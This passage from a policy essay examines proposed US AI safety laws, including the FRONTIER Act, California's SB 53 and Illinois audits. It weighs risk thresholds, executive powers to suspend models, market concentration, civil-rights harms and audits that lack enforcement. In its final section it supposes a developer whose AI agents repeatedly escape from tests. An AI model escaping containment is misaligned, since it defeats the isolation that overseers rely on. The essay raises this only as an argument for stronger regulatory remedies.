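Per-incident thresholds also miss harm that accumulates. In the earlier example of small incidents that together cost outsiders $10 billion a year, each incident would be 5,000 times too small to count. The same is true of fraud, false information and other losses spread across millions of people.

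The laws specify how large a disaster must be but not how probable, requiring only that the risk be "material". The uncertainty that makes AI hard to regulate is therefore left to a court's reading of that word. A 10 per cent chance of killing 40 people means four expected deaths, while a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 60 means 0.06. Yet only the second could count as a catastrophic risk, and only if a court considered one in 1,000 material.

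Finally, a small developer can build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. As researchers find ways to train capable models with less computing power, the threshold of 10^26 operations will cover fewer of the dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse because it would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

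Lawmakers can reasonably argue that a high threshold keeps the rules away from thousands of harmless companies, and that courts can deal with ordinary accidents. But this supports a high threshold for shutting a model down more strongly than one for reporting, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown. Near misses are also the main evidence for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

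### Too much power for the executive

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody had set comparable limits on the government. Earlier that year, the administration had imposed export controls on a leading AI company with what Cato considered almost no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, said the administration would probably do the same to other companies that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that a president can now keep a model off the market without meeting any legal test, publishing reasons or facing an appeal, and could use this power against a company whose chatbot seemed "too woke".

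Cato does not name the company, but it may be describing an episode reported by CNA, in which the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted on evidence of danger, misjudged the danger or wanted to punish a company it disliked.

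This is a strong objection to letting officials act without rules, but it does not justify having no law. The lack of a licensing system did not protect Anthropic, since the suspension came in the same month as an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing. A statute could limit what officials do and let companies challenge their decisions in court.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's limits on the government's power to suspend AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A longer order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of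 every order.

Some room for abuse would remain. The Secretary, a political appointee, would have to consult the department's AI security chief but could overrule that official. No other part of the government could cite imminent catastrophe to restrict a model, but the summary does not rule out restrictions on other grounds, so a president might still try export controls. Anthropic's draft closes more of these gaps by allowing only a federal judge to suspend a model. After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, but other developers would benefit from it too.

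The problem with relying on a judge is that the evidence will usually be weak. A judge who required proof that a disaster was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 10 per cent chance of killing thousands of people. A law that gives the decision to a court therefore needs to specify how probable the harm must be, and none of the definitions does this.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

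CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. Anthropic has written its own bill. Some critics are suspicious of this support. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks that American developers have real safety concerns but are also worried about cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

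The thresholds partly answer this objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the yearly audits in both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, and the bill reserves its licensed assessors for a few very large companies. But the cost would weigh more on a company just above the threshold than on a much larger one. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take 2 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million and 0.02 per cent at one with $50 billion.

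Large companies could also gain an advantage by shaping the standards. California requires each plan to explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and that consensus will largely be what today's leading companies already do. A newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method might have to adopt the leading companies' methods to satisfy an auditor. Governments can reduce this danger by writing standards with people from outside the industry, which is another reason for governments to employ their own specialists.

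The rules may be especially hard on models that people can download. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to shut down their systems, which no developer can do to copies on other people's computers. The bill would limit this effect by exempting an operator that earned less than $500 million from the system in the previous year. Von Thun's own remedies include stronger competition rules and requirements that make it easier for customers to switch between companies.

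A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. OpenAI could gain from compulsory audits because its rivals would also have to pay for them, which might let it spend more on safety without falling behind. Lawmakers should still ask who bears the cost of each provision, particularly when developers support audits but oppose the power to act on the results.

### Harms to rights

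In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which campaigns for civil liberties online, published a paper on outside assessment of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT warned in the paper of auditors captured by the industry and of "regulatory moats" around the leading companies. CDT also noted that the industry's proposals focus mostly on catastrophe and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties.

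Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped show how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased results. If such a system shows fewer job ads to women, those women lose opportunities they never learn about. This harm will never become an incident with 50 deaths, but it is an external cost in the sense of premise 1, at least for people who never chose the system.

One reply is that different laws can deal with different harms. The FRONTIER Act would leave general laws in place, such as those against discrimination, and would let states regulate how people use AI. Experts who check whether an AI model can help with pathogens are also unlikely to be the best judges of a hiring system, so a government could reasonably give the two tasks to different offices.

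That reply works only if the second office exists and has enough money. A legislature that has just passed a law on catastrophic risk may think it has dealt with AI. The European approach avoids this by including fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk, but this gives one regulator more to examine than its staff can cover.

### Audits without a remedy

Bogen also objected, in comments to The Deep View, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In Illinois, the auditor writes a report listing the company's failures and recommending improvements, and the company publishes a redacted version. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law. But if the auditor thinks a lawful plan is unsafe, the company may carry on with it.

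Publishing an audit report puts some pressure on the developer, since customers, investors and victims' lawyers will read it. A court could treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. The audit would then strengthen liability, but only after someone had been harmed, and only if the developer could afford the damages.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days to describe how it meant to carry out the assessor's recommendations. The assessor would then have a week to give its opinion of the response, which the developer would have to pass on to the government. A company that failed to respond would face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not directly require it to make the recommended changes. The bill tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is required, so much would depend on officials who have not yet been appointed.

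If the danger were imminent, the assessor would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Most findings will be less urgent. Suppose an assessor reported that a company's agents escaped from tests every few months and that its plan to prevent this was inadequate. No disaster would be imminent, so unless the new rules covered the case, the company could describe the plan by the deadline, pay no fine and continue testing.

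The American AI Security Act would generally make a model's release depend on following the National Security Agency's recommendations, but this pre-release review would not necessarily cover earlier internal tests. A power to order better isolation, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would suit the case of the escaping agents better and would let the company's other work continue. If the assessor turned out to be wrong, such an order would do much less harm than a suspension, so officials could justify it on weaker evidence.
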